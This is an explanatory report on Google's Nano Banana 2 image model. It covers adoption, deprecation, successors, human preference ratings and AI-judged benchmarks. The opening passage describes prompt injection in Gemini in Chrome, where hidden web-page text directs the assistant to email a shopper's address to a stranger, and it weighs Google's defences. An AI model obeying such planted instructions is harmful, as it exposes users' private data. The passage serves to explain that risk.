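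D'Silva said more about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI model will obey them instead of the user. A furniture page might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to email the shopper's address to a stranger. The shopper wouldn't see the text, but the assistant might read it along with the rest of the page.

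Google said it trained its models to recognize known threats of this kind, and that the assistant asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event. It said it also runs automated attacks against its own system to find weaknesses, and can distribute fixes quickly through Chrome's automatic updates.

The confirmation step is the most reassuring of these measures because it works even when the model misses an attack, provided the user reads what she is approving. D'Silva gave no figures for how often the trained models catch an injection, and training against known threats offers less protection against new ones. For picture editing alone, the danger is modest, because a successful attack would mostly produce the wrong picture. But the side panel also connects to Gmail, Calendar and other services, where a hidden instruction could do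 more harm. The risk comes mainly from putting image editing in the same assistant as those services, so a different image model would not remove it.

### How many people used it

Google has published usage figures for its image models, but none for Nano Banana 2 alone. Gemini app users made a billion images with Nano Banana Pro in less than two months after its release on 20 November 2025. By 19 May 2026, people had generated more than 50 billion images with all the Nano Banana models combined, according to a Google post reproduced in Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*. That averages about 188 million a day over the 266 days since the first Nano Banana launched.

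In August, Google reported that Gemini was producing more than 150 million images a day (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026*, 2026; SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is lower than the earlier average, but interest had not necessarily fallen, because the daily figure is for Gemini, while the total of 50 billion is for the models, which also run in Search, Flow and other companies' programs.

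The August figure of 150 million images a day works out to about one image per user per week, since the Gemini app had just passed a billion monthly users. Most people can't have come near the free limit of 20 images a day on most days. But use varies widely, and the limit would still frustrate someone making a picture book in an afternoon.

The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to 750 million by February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, a gain of roughly 25 million a month. From February to August, it gained about 40 million a month. The faster growth coincided with the release of Nano Banana 2 as the app's new default image model, but also with new chat models, languages and countries. Google has not published the data needed to separate their effects, such as how many new users made a picture in their first week and came back.

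The number of people who have edited a picture with Gemini in Chrome is unknown. Neowin lists Chrome among five Google products with more than three billion users each, but only some of those users live in a country where Gemini in Chrome is available, have a suitable device and open the side panel. Fewer still will have used it to edit a picture.

### From preview to retirement

Google offered Nano Banana 2 to developers as a preview for its first three months. On 28 May 2026, it moved the model to general availability, its term for a stable version that customers can build products on. It did the same that day for Nano Banana Pro, which had been in preview for six months. Google planned to shut down both previews on 25 June, giving developers four weeks to switch to the stable versions.

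To move to the stable version, most developers had to delete "preview" from the model's name in their code. Developers who found new faults in the stable version, such as the repeated patches in 4K backgrounds, could not return to the preview once it had closed.

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite on 30 June as a stable version, without a preview. Developers could now choose among Lite for speed and low cost, Nano Banana 2 for general use and Nano Banana Pro for the most demanding pictures. Nano Banana 2, which had been Google's quick, inexpensive alternative four months earlier, was now its middle option.

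Google released Nano Banana 2's replacement, Nano Banana 2.1, on 6 October. According to Google's release notes, the new model offers better pictures, text and consistency, follows prompts more closely, and gives better results in very wide and very tall formats, with the speed and low cost of a Flash model. The model's name in the API changed from gemini-3.1-flash-image to gemini-nano-banana-2.1, which made the nickname part of the official name.

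Schwartz (2026) reported in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* on the day of the release that the new version was already working in AI Mode. The new version came to Google Pics, an image tool for Workspace customers, in November.

Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 on the same day that it released the successor. A deprecated model still works, but the company advises customers to stop using it and intends to withdraw it eventually. The notice of 6 October told developers to move to Nano Banana 2.1 and said that Google had not announced a shutdown date. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notes from 27 October to 3 December, has no entry about shutting down Nano Banana 2. Developers who still depend on the model should check Google's separate deprecations page, which gives dates for individual models, because the release notes don't establish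 how much time is left.

The notice period may be short, since Google recently gave users of the first Nano Banana's preview six weeks and users of the Imagen 4 models nine. With several of its text models, Google has instead automatically redirected requests to a newer model. On 8 October, for example, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google did the same with Nano Banana 2, programs would keep running, but their pictures would come from a different model. A publisher halfway through an illustrated series might notice that the characters had changed slightly, and a researcher repeating an experiment would no longer be testing the same system.

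Nano Banana 2 was Google's recommended model in its class for just over seven months, and the stable version for just over four. Businesses that adopt such a model have to plan to replace it within the year.

### Nano Banana 3

Google's pages date Nano Banana 3, the next full version, to 8 December 2026, nine weeks after Nano Banana 2.1. *Introducing Nano Banana 3 and a fresh new image experience in Gemini* (Trono and Manzari, 2026) presented it with custom styles and tools for precise editing. Its main purpose was to correct a familiar fault in Nano Banana 2. According to *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026), changing one small detail with an AI editor can disturb parts of the picture that the user was happy with.

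Nano Banana 3 identifies the outline of each object in a picture. A user can select an object, such as a sofa, by tapping it, scribbling on it or naming it, and Google promises that the edit will leave everything else unchanged. The model can also separate a flat picture into layers for the background, the objects and the text, filling in whatever the objects had covered. With Nano Banana 2, users had to describe what should stay the same, and the model might still change it. If the layers work as Google describes, many edits would no longer need that description.

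Nano Banana 3 also adds several features for designers. It can make pictures with transparent backgrounds, match an exact color code and apply a particular font. Through the API and Flow, it can also produce vector graphics, which store shapes and letters as editable objects instead of pixels, so a designer can correct a misspelled word by typing. With Nano Banana 2, the only way to fix a misspelling was to have the model try again.

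Google (2026) explained in its announcement for Flow that Nano Banana 3 generates pictures at only 1K or 2K and then enlarges them to 4K or 8K, whereas its predecessors, Nano Banana 2 and 2.1, generate them at up to 4K. Enlargement can sharpen edges and textures, but it won't correct a letter that the model drew wrongly. Nano Banana 3 still accepts up to 14 reference images.

Google began rolling out Nano Banana 3 in the Gemini app, Search, Flow and other products on the same day, and made it available in design programs from other companies, including Adobe and Figma. In the Gemini app, one prompt could now return up to four pictures for comparison, or up to ten for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Keverenge reports that everyone 18 or over could use the model there, within limits that depended on their subscription.

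## Side-by-side votes by people

Much of the evidence comparing Nano Banana 2 with Nano Banana Pro and rival models comes from people who looked at two pictures and chose one. Google DeepMind collected such choices for the model card. Two public websites collect them continuously from anyone willing to vote, which allows an outside check on Google's figures.

### How votes become a rating

Before launching the first Nano Banana, Google tested it on Arena, a blind-voting site then called LMArena. Visitors' prompts there cover subjects such as photography, product design, portraits and abstract art, according to CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, which tracks the site's results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, bases its *Text to Image Leaderboard* on similar blind votes by its users on a separate site.

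Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle outside a bakery. One picture has lovely morning light, but the bicycle has no pedals. The other shows a complete bicycle in flat light. Two sensible people might choose differently, and their votes would show which picture each preferred but not why.

A leaderboard turns thousands of these choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and a win over a highly rated rival counts for more than a win over a weak one. The gap between two ratings gives the share of votes that each model should expect when they meet. On the usual scale, the formula for model A against model B is:

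expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In Google's test of overall preference for images made from text, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,079 with thinking and search, and Nano Banana Pro scored 1,021. Under the standard Elo formula, this gap means that if raters compared the two models on 100 prompts like those in the test, they would choose Nano Banana 2 about 58 times and Pro about 42 times.

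A model's share of the votes grows more slowly as its lead widens. A 100-point lead means 64% of the votes, a 200-point lead means 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

Only the gap between two ratings on the same scale is meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's rating on a leaderboard would leave the expected vote shares unchanged, so Nano Banana 2's 1,079 on Google's card can't be compared with its 1,280 on Arena. Ratings from two different model cards can't be compared either.

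Each rating on Google's card has an error range, because a different batch of votes would have produced a slightly different number. For the overall scores, the range is 7 points either way for Nano Banana 2 and 5 for Pro. If both scores fall within their ranges, the gap is between 46 and 70 points, and the expected share is between 57% and 60%. Chance in the voting is therefore unlikely to explain Nano Banana 2's lead.

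### Google's own comparisons

Google used a new collection of prompts covering text, style, characters, reasoning, infographics and other abilities. It also used prompts drawn from popular uses of the first Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, to check that the new model had not become noticeably worse at them. For overall preference and visual quality, it used an existing benchmark, GenAI-Bench. The card does not give the number of raters or votes, or describe the raters.

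The card has two columns for Nano Banana 2. The first shows the model with thinking, text search and image search. The second is labeled only with the model's name. It presumably shows the model with minimal thinking and no search (the "basic setting" here), since users can't switch thinking off.

| What raters compared | Nano Banana 2, thinking and search | Nano Banana 2, basic | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana |
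|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictures from text** | | | | | |
| Overall preference | 1,079 ± 7 | 1,073 ± 5 | 1,021 ± 5 | 1,047 ± 5 | 942 ± 6 |
| Visual quality | 1,140 ± 6 | 1,129 ± 6 | 1,043 ± 5 | 975 ± 5 | 929 ± 6 |
| Infographics (factuality) | 1,114 ± 14 | 1,074 ± 12 | 1,102 ± 13 | 985 ± 12 | 881 ± 13 |
| **Editing** | | | | | |
| General | 1,065 ± 9 | 1,047 ± 9 | 1,051 ± 10 | 995 ± 8 | 913 ± 9 |
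| Characters | 1,056 ± 7 | 1,049 ± 7 | 1,050 ± 8 | 1,025 ± 7 | 952 ± 7 |
| Creative | 1,023 ± 7 | 1,031 ± 7 | 1,004 ± 7 | 1,017 ± 7 | 976 ± 7 |
| Objects and environments | 1,029 ± 8 | 1,018 ± 8 | 1,042 ± 10 | 976 ± 8 | 945 ± 8 |
| One to three input images | 1,037 ± 8 | 1,016 ± 8 | 1,056 ± 12 | 1,014 ± 9 | 919 ± 9 |
| Stylization | 1,045 ± 7 | 1,031 ± 7 | 1,045 ± 9 | 996 ± 7 | 862 ± 8 |

For ordinary pictures made from text, Nano Banana 2 beat the more expensive Pro at both settings. Its lead was largest in visual quality, at 97 points with thinking and search, or 64% of the votes. GPT Image 1.5 was 68 points behind Pro in visual quality but 26 points ahead in overall preference, so raters must have valued something else in its pictures, perhaps how closely they followed the prompt.

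The two settings differ most on infographics. With thinking and search, Nano Banana 2 scored 12 points more than Pro, which is effectively a tie given the error ranges. At the basic setting it scored 28 points less, which corresponds to an expected 54% of the votes for Pro. The first column adds thinking and both kinds of search together, so the card doesn't show which of them made the difference. Search is a likely reason, since an infographic depends on facts that the model may not have learned.

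It's also unclear how much the infographics row reflects human judgment, because Google DeepMind mentions an automatic rater for factuality among its methods but doesn't say which results came from it.

In editing, Nano Banana 2 and Pro were close on most tasks. Nano Banana 2 did better on creative edits, and the gaps in general and character editing were too small to be meaningful at either setting. Pro scored higher on changes to objects and environments and on requests with up to three input images. With thinking and search, Nano Banana 2 trailed by 13 points on the first task and 19 on the second, and the error ranges overlapped, though barely on the second. At the basic setting, it trailed by 24 and 40 points, and the ranges did not overlap. A 40-point gap means voters would prefer Pro's edit about 56% of the time.

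A shop that wants to show its own lamp on a customer's table needs both skills where Pro led. Pro's lead is still modest, and at 1K a second attempt with the cheaper model might well be worth more than those 40 points.

Google also compared its models with Seedream 5.0 Lite, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Grok Imagine Image Pro, from Elon Musk's xAI. Seedream scored lower than Nano Banana 2 on every task. Grok came closest in editing objects and environments, where it scored 1,022, about the same as Nano Banana 2's 1,018 at the basic setting.

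The card lists text rendering, visual design, doodle-based editing and editing over several turns among the abilities tested, but gives no separate rating for any of them. The lack of a text rating is the most awkward omission, because legible writing was one of Google's main promises and the card for Pro included one. The tests with up to three input images are also weak evidence of how the model handles 14, the maximum Google advertised.

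### Which setting people used

The second column matches the API's default settings, so developers had to turn on the extra features to get the results in the first column.

It is harder to tell which column applies to the Gemini app. The app lacked image search at launch, so its users could not have had everything in the first column, and the card doesn't match its columns to the app's Fast, Thinking and Pro modes. Some app users may have had more thinking than the basic setting provides, but the second column is probably the safer guide to what most received.

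At launch, Raisinghani promised Pro's abilities at Flash speed. Raters were satisfied with picture quality at the basic setting, but on infographics, the task that depends most on knowledge, Nano Banana 2 matched Pro only with extra features that increase delay and cost.

### Public votes at launch

Before Nano Banana 2 arrived, Google and OpenAI were almost level. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which copied Arena's rankings in February 2026, lists GPT Image 1.5 first with a score of 1,248 and Nano Banana Pro at 2K resolution second with 1,237. Each had more than 41,000 votes and an error range of 5 points. The best model from any other company scored more than 50 points lower.

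*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* gives the standings shortly after the launch:

| Leaderboard | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, pictures from text | 1,280 | 1,238 | 1,248 |
| Artificial Analysis, pictures from text | 1,264 | 1,220 | 1,268 |
| Arena, editing | 1,401 | 1,398 | 1,407 |
| Artificial Analysis, editing | 1,233 | 1,250 | 1,268 |

For images made from text, public votes support Google's finding that people prefer Nano Banana 2 to the more expensive Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana 2 led by 42 points on Arena and 44 on Artificial Analysis, and either gap means it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Google's own figures imply 57% or 58%, depending on the setting. The three groups of voters used different prompts.

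The two models were closer in editing. On Artificial Analysis, Pro led by 17 points, which means it would be expected to win 52% of the votes between them. Nano Banana 2 had an insignificant lead of 3 points on Arena. These results agree reasonably well with Google's table, in which each model was better at some kinds of edit.

Google's results and the public votes differ more on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. In general editing, Google's raters put Nano Banana 2 ahead of it by 70 points with thinking and search, or 52 at the basic setting. Voters on Artificial Analysis put GPT Image 1.5 ahead by 35. These gaps imply that Nano Banana 2 would win 57% to 60% of votes between the two models among Google's raters, but 45% on Artificial Analysis.

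The choice of prompts may explain part of this. Google took some of its prompts from popular uses of its own models, and people tend to keep using a model for what it does well. The settings may also have differed, since Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 1.5 at its high setting and Google doesn't specify a setting in its card. The public votes are better evidence for choosing between Google and OpenAI because neither company selected the prompts.

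Some early scores were based on few votes. On Arena, Nano Banana 2's editing score came from about 3,000 votes, compared with around 50,000 for GPT Image 1.5. A simple calculation that assumes evenly matched models puts the margin of error for 3,000 votes at about 12 points either way, so the 6-point gap between the two models could easily have been due to chance.

AIgazine, a technology news site, reported that Nano Banana 2 had taken first place on Artificial Analysis with 1,272 points from 2,721 samples, four points ahead of GPT Image 1.5. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists the model in second place with 1,264, and by June its score had fallen to 1,255. The model had probably changed little, if at all, but more votes had come in and new competitors had joined the comparison.

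### GPT Image 2 and later rivals

From January to April 2026, Google and OpenAI traded first place on Arena by small margins while most other models stayed below 1,200, according to Arena (2026). OpenAI then released GPT Image 2, which entered at 1,512. Arena announced that its 242-point lead over the runner-up, Nano Banana 2 with web search, was the widest the site had recorded. By the formula, voters would choose OpenAI's picture over Google's 80% of the time. GPT Image 2 also led the next-best model by 125 points in editing a single image and by 90 in editing several, which by the same formula would give it 67% and 63% of the votes.

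Artificial Analysis recorded a much smaller lead for GPT Image 2. In June, it scored GPT Image 2 at 1,339 after 11,488 comparisons and Nano Banana 2 at 1,255, in fourth place. The 84-point gap corresponds to GPT Image 2 winning 62% of the votes between the two. GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 tied for second place at 1,265.

The gap between 62% and 80% is far too large to be due to chance. The sites have different voters and prompts, and may have run the models at different settings. Voters on both sites clearly preferred GPT Image 2, but how often a particular person would prefer it depends heavily on what they ask for.

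A blog post hosted by Duke University (2026) attributes OpenAI's lead on Arena to planning. It says GPT Image 2 works out the layout and checks the text before it draws, while the Nano Banana models are fast "pattern matchers". That label fits Nano Banana 2 poorly, because it also has a thinking stage and can draw trial images. Having a planning step therefore can't fully explain the lead, though OpenAI's model may well plan better.

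Other companies passed Nano Banana 2 over the summer. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 reached second place on Arena in August, behind GPT Image 2, as 钟 (2026) reported in *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二*. It also came first in Arena's text rendering ranking, about 90 points ahead of Microsoft's previous model. These votes gave Microsoft evidence of its model's ability to render text, which Google's card did not rate for Nano Banana 2.

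Nano Banana 2 was second in Arena's text-to-image ranking in April, with 1,270 points. By early October, it was 11th. At the end of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered in 11th place with 1,296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings. Much of Nano Banana 2's fall in rank came from better models arriving above it.

### The comparison with Nano Banana 2.1

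Google's successor, Nano Banana 2.1, was among the models that overtook Nano Banana 2. According to 新智元's *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (2026), a Chinese report on its October launch, Nano Banana 2.1 ranked fifth on Arena for generating images from text. It ranked sixth for editing a single image, where Nano Banana 2 was 14th. For editing several images, it ranked fourth, behind three OpenAI models, while Nano Banana 2 was seventh.

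In Google's model card for Nano Banana 2.1, the new model scored 1,106 for keeping several characters consistent, 128 points more than Nano Banana 2. That lead corresponds to 68% of raters' votes between the two. Google had promised this consistency in February, when it released Nano Banana 2. Such a large gain in seven months suggests that the older model still had much room for improvement.

For masked editing, in which the user marks the area to change, Nano Banana 2.1 scored 1,049, which was 84 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 and 122 ahead of Pro. Nano Banana 2 therefore scored 38 points higher than Pro, even though its model card listed persistent ink and partly followed instructions as known problems. With that lead, it would have won about 55% of the votes against Pro.

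新智元 also reports that Nano Banana 2.1 outscored Pro on every task in the new card, even without thinking. Nano Banana 2 had outscored Pro on only some tasks. A 1K image from the new model costs $0.034, half as much as one from Nano Banana 2, although Google raised the price of text and thinking from $3 to $7.50 per million tokens. With 1,000 tokens of thinking, a 1K image costs about $0.042, compared with $0.07 for Nano Banana 2. On these figures, few people starting a new project would have reason to choose the older model.

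### What the votes miss

Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search tied with Pro in Google's human ratings for infographics, but Pro scored almost 50% higher than Nano Banana 2 on the automatic accuracy test that Google published with Nano Banana 2.1. 新智元 gives the accuracy scores as 0.179 for Nano Banana 2, 0.265 for Pro and 0.521 for Nano Banana 2.1. The two tests may have used different prompts and settings, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. An inaccurate image can also win votes, because raters may choose the clearer of two diagrams without checking every detail.

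Fidelity to an original is hard to judge for a similar reason. Suppose two models restore a damaged photograph of someone's grandfather. A stranger can tell which face is sharper, but only someone who knew him, or has another picture of him, can tell whether it still looks like him. Voters may therefore prefer a model that invents a convincing nose to one that leaves the nose blurred.

Votes are also weak evidence about needs that the voters didn't share. In the February rankings, Pro scored 1,237 at 2K and 1,233 in its other entry, presumably at 1K, so the extra pixels made no measurable difference to people looking at a screen. They would matter a great deal to someone printing a poster. Someone who needs labels in Tamil, or the same mascot in 40 scenes, can't assume that an average over other people's prompts applies to their own.

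An Elo rating combines all of a model's contests into one number, which can hide how the model does against a particular competitor. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals judged leading models. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear advantage in direct comparisons with them. Rebules observed that once image models become good enough, "people stop agreeing on which image is better". The professionals found no model that was best for everything and recommended Nano Banana 2 for fast iteration.

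Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) similarly found that neither model won all four of its tests, which ranged from generating a picture to combining several references. OpenAI's model was more than six months newer, and one model cost twice as much as the other. Four tests are too few to rank the models, but they can reveal a weakness that matters for a particular job.

A company that regularly needs images can hold its own vote using its own prompts. It would need about 150 comparisons to distinguish a 58% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence. Generating 150 pairs with Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro at 1K resolution would cost about $30.

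## Benchmarks scored by AI judges

People who vote on pictures rarely check every label, number and arrow. Automatically scored benchmarks are meant to do that checking. Every model gets the same prompts, and another AI model, called the judge, inspects the pictures. The judge usually answers a checklist of questions about each picture, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms, and a formula turns the answers into a score. This is cheaper than hiring people and easier to repeat, but the score depends on which questions the benchmark's makers chose and how accurately the judge interprets the pictures.

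Nano Banana 2 came clearly behind Nano Banana Pro on one such benchmark, and almost level with it on two others.

### From a prompt to a score

*BizGenEval*, a March 2026 paper by Li, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft and three Chinese universities, tested 26 models on commercial design. Its 400 prompts cover slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. For each kind of design, 20 prompts test layout, 20 test attributes such as color and quantity, 20 test written text and 20 test knowledge. Each prompt has 20 yes-or-no questions.

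One prompt specifies a flat infographic on a cream background. A burnt-orange bar at the top should contain the title "BUSINESS NAME GOES HERE", and a teal bar below it should read "CUSTOMER SERVICE PILLARS". Below the bars, there should be a row of exactly seven pink tiles, each with a black icon: speech bubbles, a trophy, people with a heart, a head, a light bulb, a handshake and an eye. The design should also include seven orange text panels.

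The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the finished picture and all 20 questions at once. The questions include whether there are exactly seven pink squares in a single row, whether the fourth square contains a head in profile, and whether the headings are bold and not italic.

If a model mistakenly draws a second trophy, the row has eight tiles and the head moves to the fifth, so one error produces two wrong answers. Putting one heading in italics would add a third.

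Ten of the 20 questions are easy and ten are hard, and each set has its own score:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of mistakes)

If all three mistakes fall in the hard set, the picture scores 40 out of 100 on the hard questions, where an ordinary percentage would give it 70, and 100 on the easy ones. Five mistakes reduce the score to zero, although half the answers are right. The authors chose this penalty to spread the models' scores further apart.

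### Pro's lead on the hard questions

Li and colleagues report that Nano Banana 2 averaged 68.5 on the hard questions and 92.5 on the easy ones, while Pro averaged 76.7 and 93.7.

| | Nano Banana 2, hard | Nano Banana Pro, hard | Nano Banana 2, easy | Nano Banana Pro, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By ability** | | | | |
| Layout | 68.4 | 72.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Attributes | 57.4 | 65.6 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
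| Text | 83.4 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Knowledge | 64.6 | 82.6 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| **By kind of design** | | | | |
| Slides | 73.8 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Web pages | 71.2 | 77.5 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Posters | 67.5 | 76.5 | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| Charts | 60.2 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| Scientific figures | 69.5 | 74.2 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| **Average** | 68.5 | 76.7 | 92.5 | 93.7 |

The easy questions cover basics, such as whether a title is present and roughly in the right place. Both models answer nearly all of them correctly, so their scores can't differ much. Pro does better on the hard questions, which require exact counts, positions and facts.

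The penalty makes the gap look larger than it is. The scores work out to about 1.6 mistakes per ten hard questions for Nano Banana 2 and about 1.2 for Pro, though the true numbers may be slightly higher because the formula ignores mistakes after the fifth. The 8.2-point gap therefore amounts to about four more wrong answers per hundred. This is a real difference over 4,000 hard questions, but many individual pictures from the two models would be equally accurate.

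More than half of the gap comes from the knowledge prompts, on which Nano Banana 2 made about twice as many hard mistakes as Pro (roughly 1.8 per picture, compared with 0.9). These prompts deliberately leave out the facts that the checklist tests. One is for a slide about "elephant toothpaste", a foaming chemistry demonstration, with a balanced equation and a table of catalysts with plausible reaction rates. The table has to show that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast. Another is for a six-panel figure on a medical test for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1.9% chance of being ill. The model has to calculate that probability and show in the figure why most positive results are false.

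Li and colleagues ran every model at its default settings. For Nano Banana 2, that means minimal thinking and no search, so the result is a fair guide to what a developer gets without changing anything. It doesn't show how much of the gap the model could close with more thinking and search. With both, its infographics matched Pro's in Google's human ratings. Pro also scored well ahead in Google's automatic accuracy test.

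Nano Banana 2 still came second of the 26 models on the hard questions, almost 20 points ahead of Seedream 5.0 in third place. GPT Image 1.5 scored only 35.9.

### A near tie on Qwen-Image-Bench

Two months later, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen image models, published a broader benchmark. *Qwen-Image-Bench* compared 18 models on 1,000 prompts, each given in both Chinese and English. On the Chinese prompts, Nano Banana 2 scored 59.82 and Pro scored 59.45. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led with 64.69.

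*LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a September paper about a new open image model, compares that model with others on Qwen-Image-Bench. The paper's Chinese scores for all 18 of the original models match Alibaba's to the second decimal place, so its table reprints Alibaba's results and adds no independent evidence about Google's models. The table also gives English scores of 59.59 for Nano Banana 2 and 59.33 for Pro.

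Alibaba's judge does not use a separate checklist for each prompt. It assesses every picture against whichever of 56 general criteria apply, from lighting and anatomy to the design of a game character. A clear defect earns 0 points, an acceptable result 60 and an exceptional one 100. The scores are averaged within five areas, and the overall score gives each area equal weight:

| Area, Chinese prompts | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
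|---|---|---|
| Quality | 54.77 | 55.67 |
| Aesthetics | 61.08 | 60.26 |
| Match to the prompt | 62.40 | 61.25 |
| Real-world fidelity | 54.28 | 54.07 |
| Creative generation | 67.05 | 66.23 |

These scores have no stated margin of error, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. Two of them change direction depending on the prompt's language. In real-world fidelity, which includes knowledge, Nano Banana 2 was 0.2 points ahead with Chinese prompts and 1.25 behind with English ones. In creative generation, it was 0.8 points ahead in Chinese and 0.05 behind in English.

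Knowledge has much less influence on Qwen-Image-Bench's overall score than on BizGenEval's, where it accounts for a quarter of the prompts. In Qwen-Image-Bench, world knowledge is one of 23 subdivisions, alongside others such as style and resolution, so a model's weakness in difficult facts could have almost no effect on its average.

In the detailed scores, none of the 18 models got above 20.9 for anatomy with the Chinese prompts. An acceptable picture earns 60, so the judge must have found a clear anatomical defect in at least 65% of the relevant pictures, even for the best model. The best scores were 31.9 for physical logic and 42.6 for animals. Choosing Pro over Nano Banana 2 would not avoid these problems.

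### Exam questions and simple objects

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on drawing problems like those in school and university exams. Its 1,000 prompts cover ten subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, music and history. Each prompt comes with a correct reference picture and about seven marking points.

GenExam has two scores. Under the strict one, a picture counts only if every marking point is right and the spelling, logic and readability are almost perfect, so a drawing of a molecule with one missing atom gets no credit. The relaxed score gives partial credit, with 70% of the weight on the marking points. Pro scored 70.2 on the strict score and 93.0 on the relaxed one, so most of its failures were nearly correct. GPT Image 1.5 scored 42.5 and 81.5.

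Google also tested Nano Banana 2 on part of GenExam, with experts rating the images. Google DeepMind mentions this test in the model card but gives no score. Expert ratings of exam drawings would have been better evidence of the model's knowledge than most of the ratings on the card.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, gives scores for mathematics alone on its page *Text-to-Image on GenExam Math (Overall)*. Nano Banana 2 scores 56.3 under the strict rule and 87.8 under the relaxed one, compared with 55.6 and 86.3 for Pro. The percentages are consistent with a set of 151 problems, which would mean that Nano Banana 2 drew 85 correctly under the strict rule and Pro drew 84, effectively a tie. This suggests that the weakness in knowledge that BizGenEval found doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning. Geometry prompts state most of what the model needs, whereas the elephant toothpaste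 slide requires it to recall a fact.

Nano Banana 2 still has trouble with simpler prompts too. GenEval2 tests whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Nano Banana 2 at 97.0 for objects, 95.1 for their attributes, 83.7 for position, 76.4 for counting and 56.1 for verbs, meaning actions such as one animal chasing another. The first Nano Banana scored lower for position (70.2) and counting (70.1).

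The table also scores the first Nano Banana much higher than its successor at drawing actions (86.7 for verbs), but the comparison is doubtful because He and colleagues took the older model's result from public data and appear to have tested Nano Banana 2 themselves. The public verb scores in their table are all above 57, while none from their own tests of two open models is above 54. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scores 71.1 in the public data, while a later version scores 22.1 in their own test. A difference in how the tests were run is a more likely explanation than such a large drop in ability, and it could also affect Nano Banana 2's score.

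### Can a Gemini model judge another Gemini model?

BizGenEval's judge is Gemini 3 Flash, the model on which Google built Nano Banana 2. This could raise Nano Banana 2's score, because the judge might favor the kind of picture Nano Banana 2 makes, or because both models might get the same facts wrong. If Gemini 3 Flash wrongly treats yeast as the faster catalyst, Nano Banana 2 may draw that mistake and the judge may mark it correct.

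Such a bias can't easily explain Pro's lead, since Nano Banana 2 is more closely related to the judge and still scored lower. Pro's true advantage may even be larger than the scores suggest. But the bias could exaggerate both Google models' lead over their competitors. GenExam is a useful check on this because its main judge is OpenAI's GPT-5. Under its strict rule, Pro scored almost 28 points higher than OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, so Google's lead over that model in accurate diagrams doesn't depend on a Google judge.

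Li and colleagues at Microsoft compared their judge's answers with those of people experienced in design or reading data. Nine of the 59 participants failed simple control questions. The other 50 answered ten questions each, about 500 in all, and the judge agreed with them 90.9% of the time. Because two markers who both say yes to most questions will often agree by chance, the team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. It was 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 84.2% of the time, which is a good reason to use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge even though it is related to Nano Banana 2.

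The check included pictures from Pro and four other models but none from Nano Banana 2, so it can't rule out that the judge overlooks mistakes particular to that model. The judge also disagreed with people on about 9% of questions, more than twice the four-point difference in accuracy between the two Google models. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but errors that favored one model would skew the comparison. Repeating the marking three times barely changed the scores, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right.

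Li and colleagues at Alibaba criticized another benchmark for using Gemini 2.5 both to judge images and to label training data for a new judge. They argued that this "merely reproduces one MLLM's worldview at scale" (an MLLM is a language model that can also process images). They instead trained a judge on more than 130,000 pictures scored by people. The 80 raters had art-school degrees, and at least three of them scored each picture without knowing which model had made it.

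The resulting judge ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order as a separate group of experts, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the Chinese prompts, but the two differed widely on the gaps between some models. The experts gave Nano Banana 2 an average of 8.71 out of 10, Pro 8.63 and GPT Image 1.5 7.43. The judge placed GPT Image 1.5 between the two Google models, with all three less than 0.4 points apart. It also scored Pro higher than Nano Banana 2 on picture quality, whereas the experts scored Nano Banana 2 slightly higher. The experts' ratings are better evidence of a near tie between the Google models than the small differences in the judge's scores.

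Alibaba had a commercial interest in the result, and it built the judge on one of its own language models. But both the judge and the experts ranked its best image model, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, only fifth. Microsoft also makes image models, though none is among the 26 models in BizGenEval. Neither ranking shows an obvious attempt to push Google down.

Changing the judge doesn't always change the ranking. Wang (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap*, repeated a different comparison of image models with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-5 mini, and the image models ranked in the same order.

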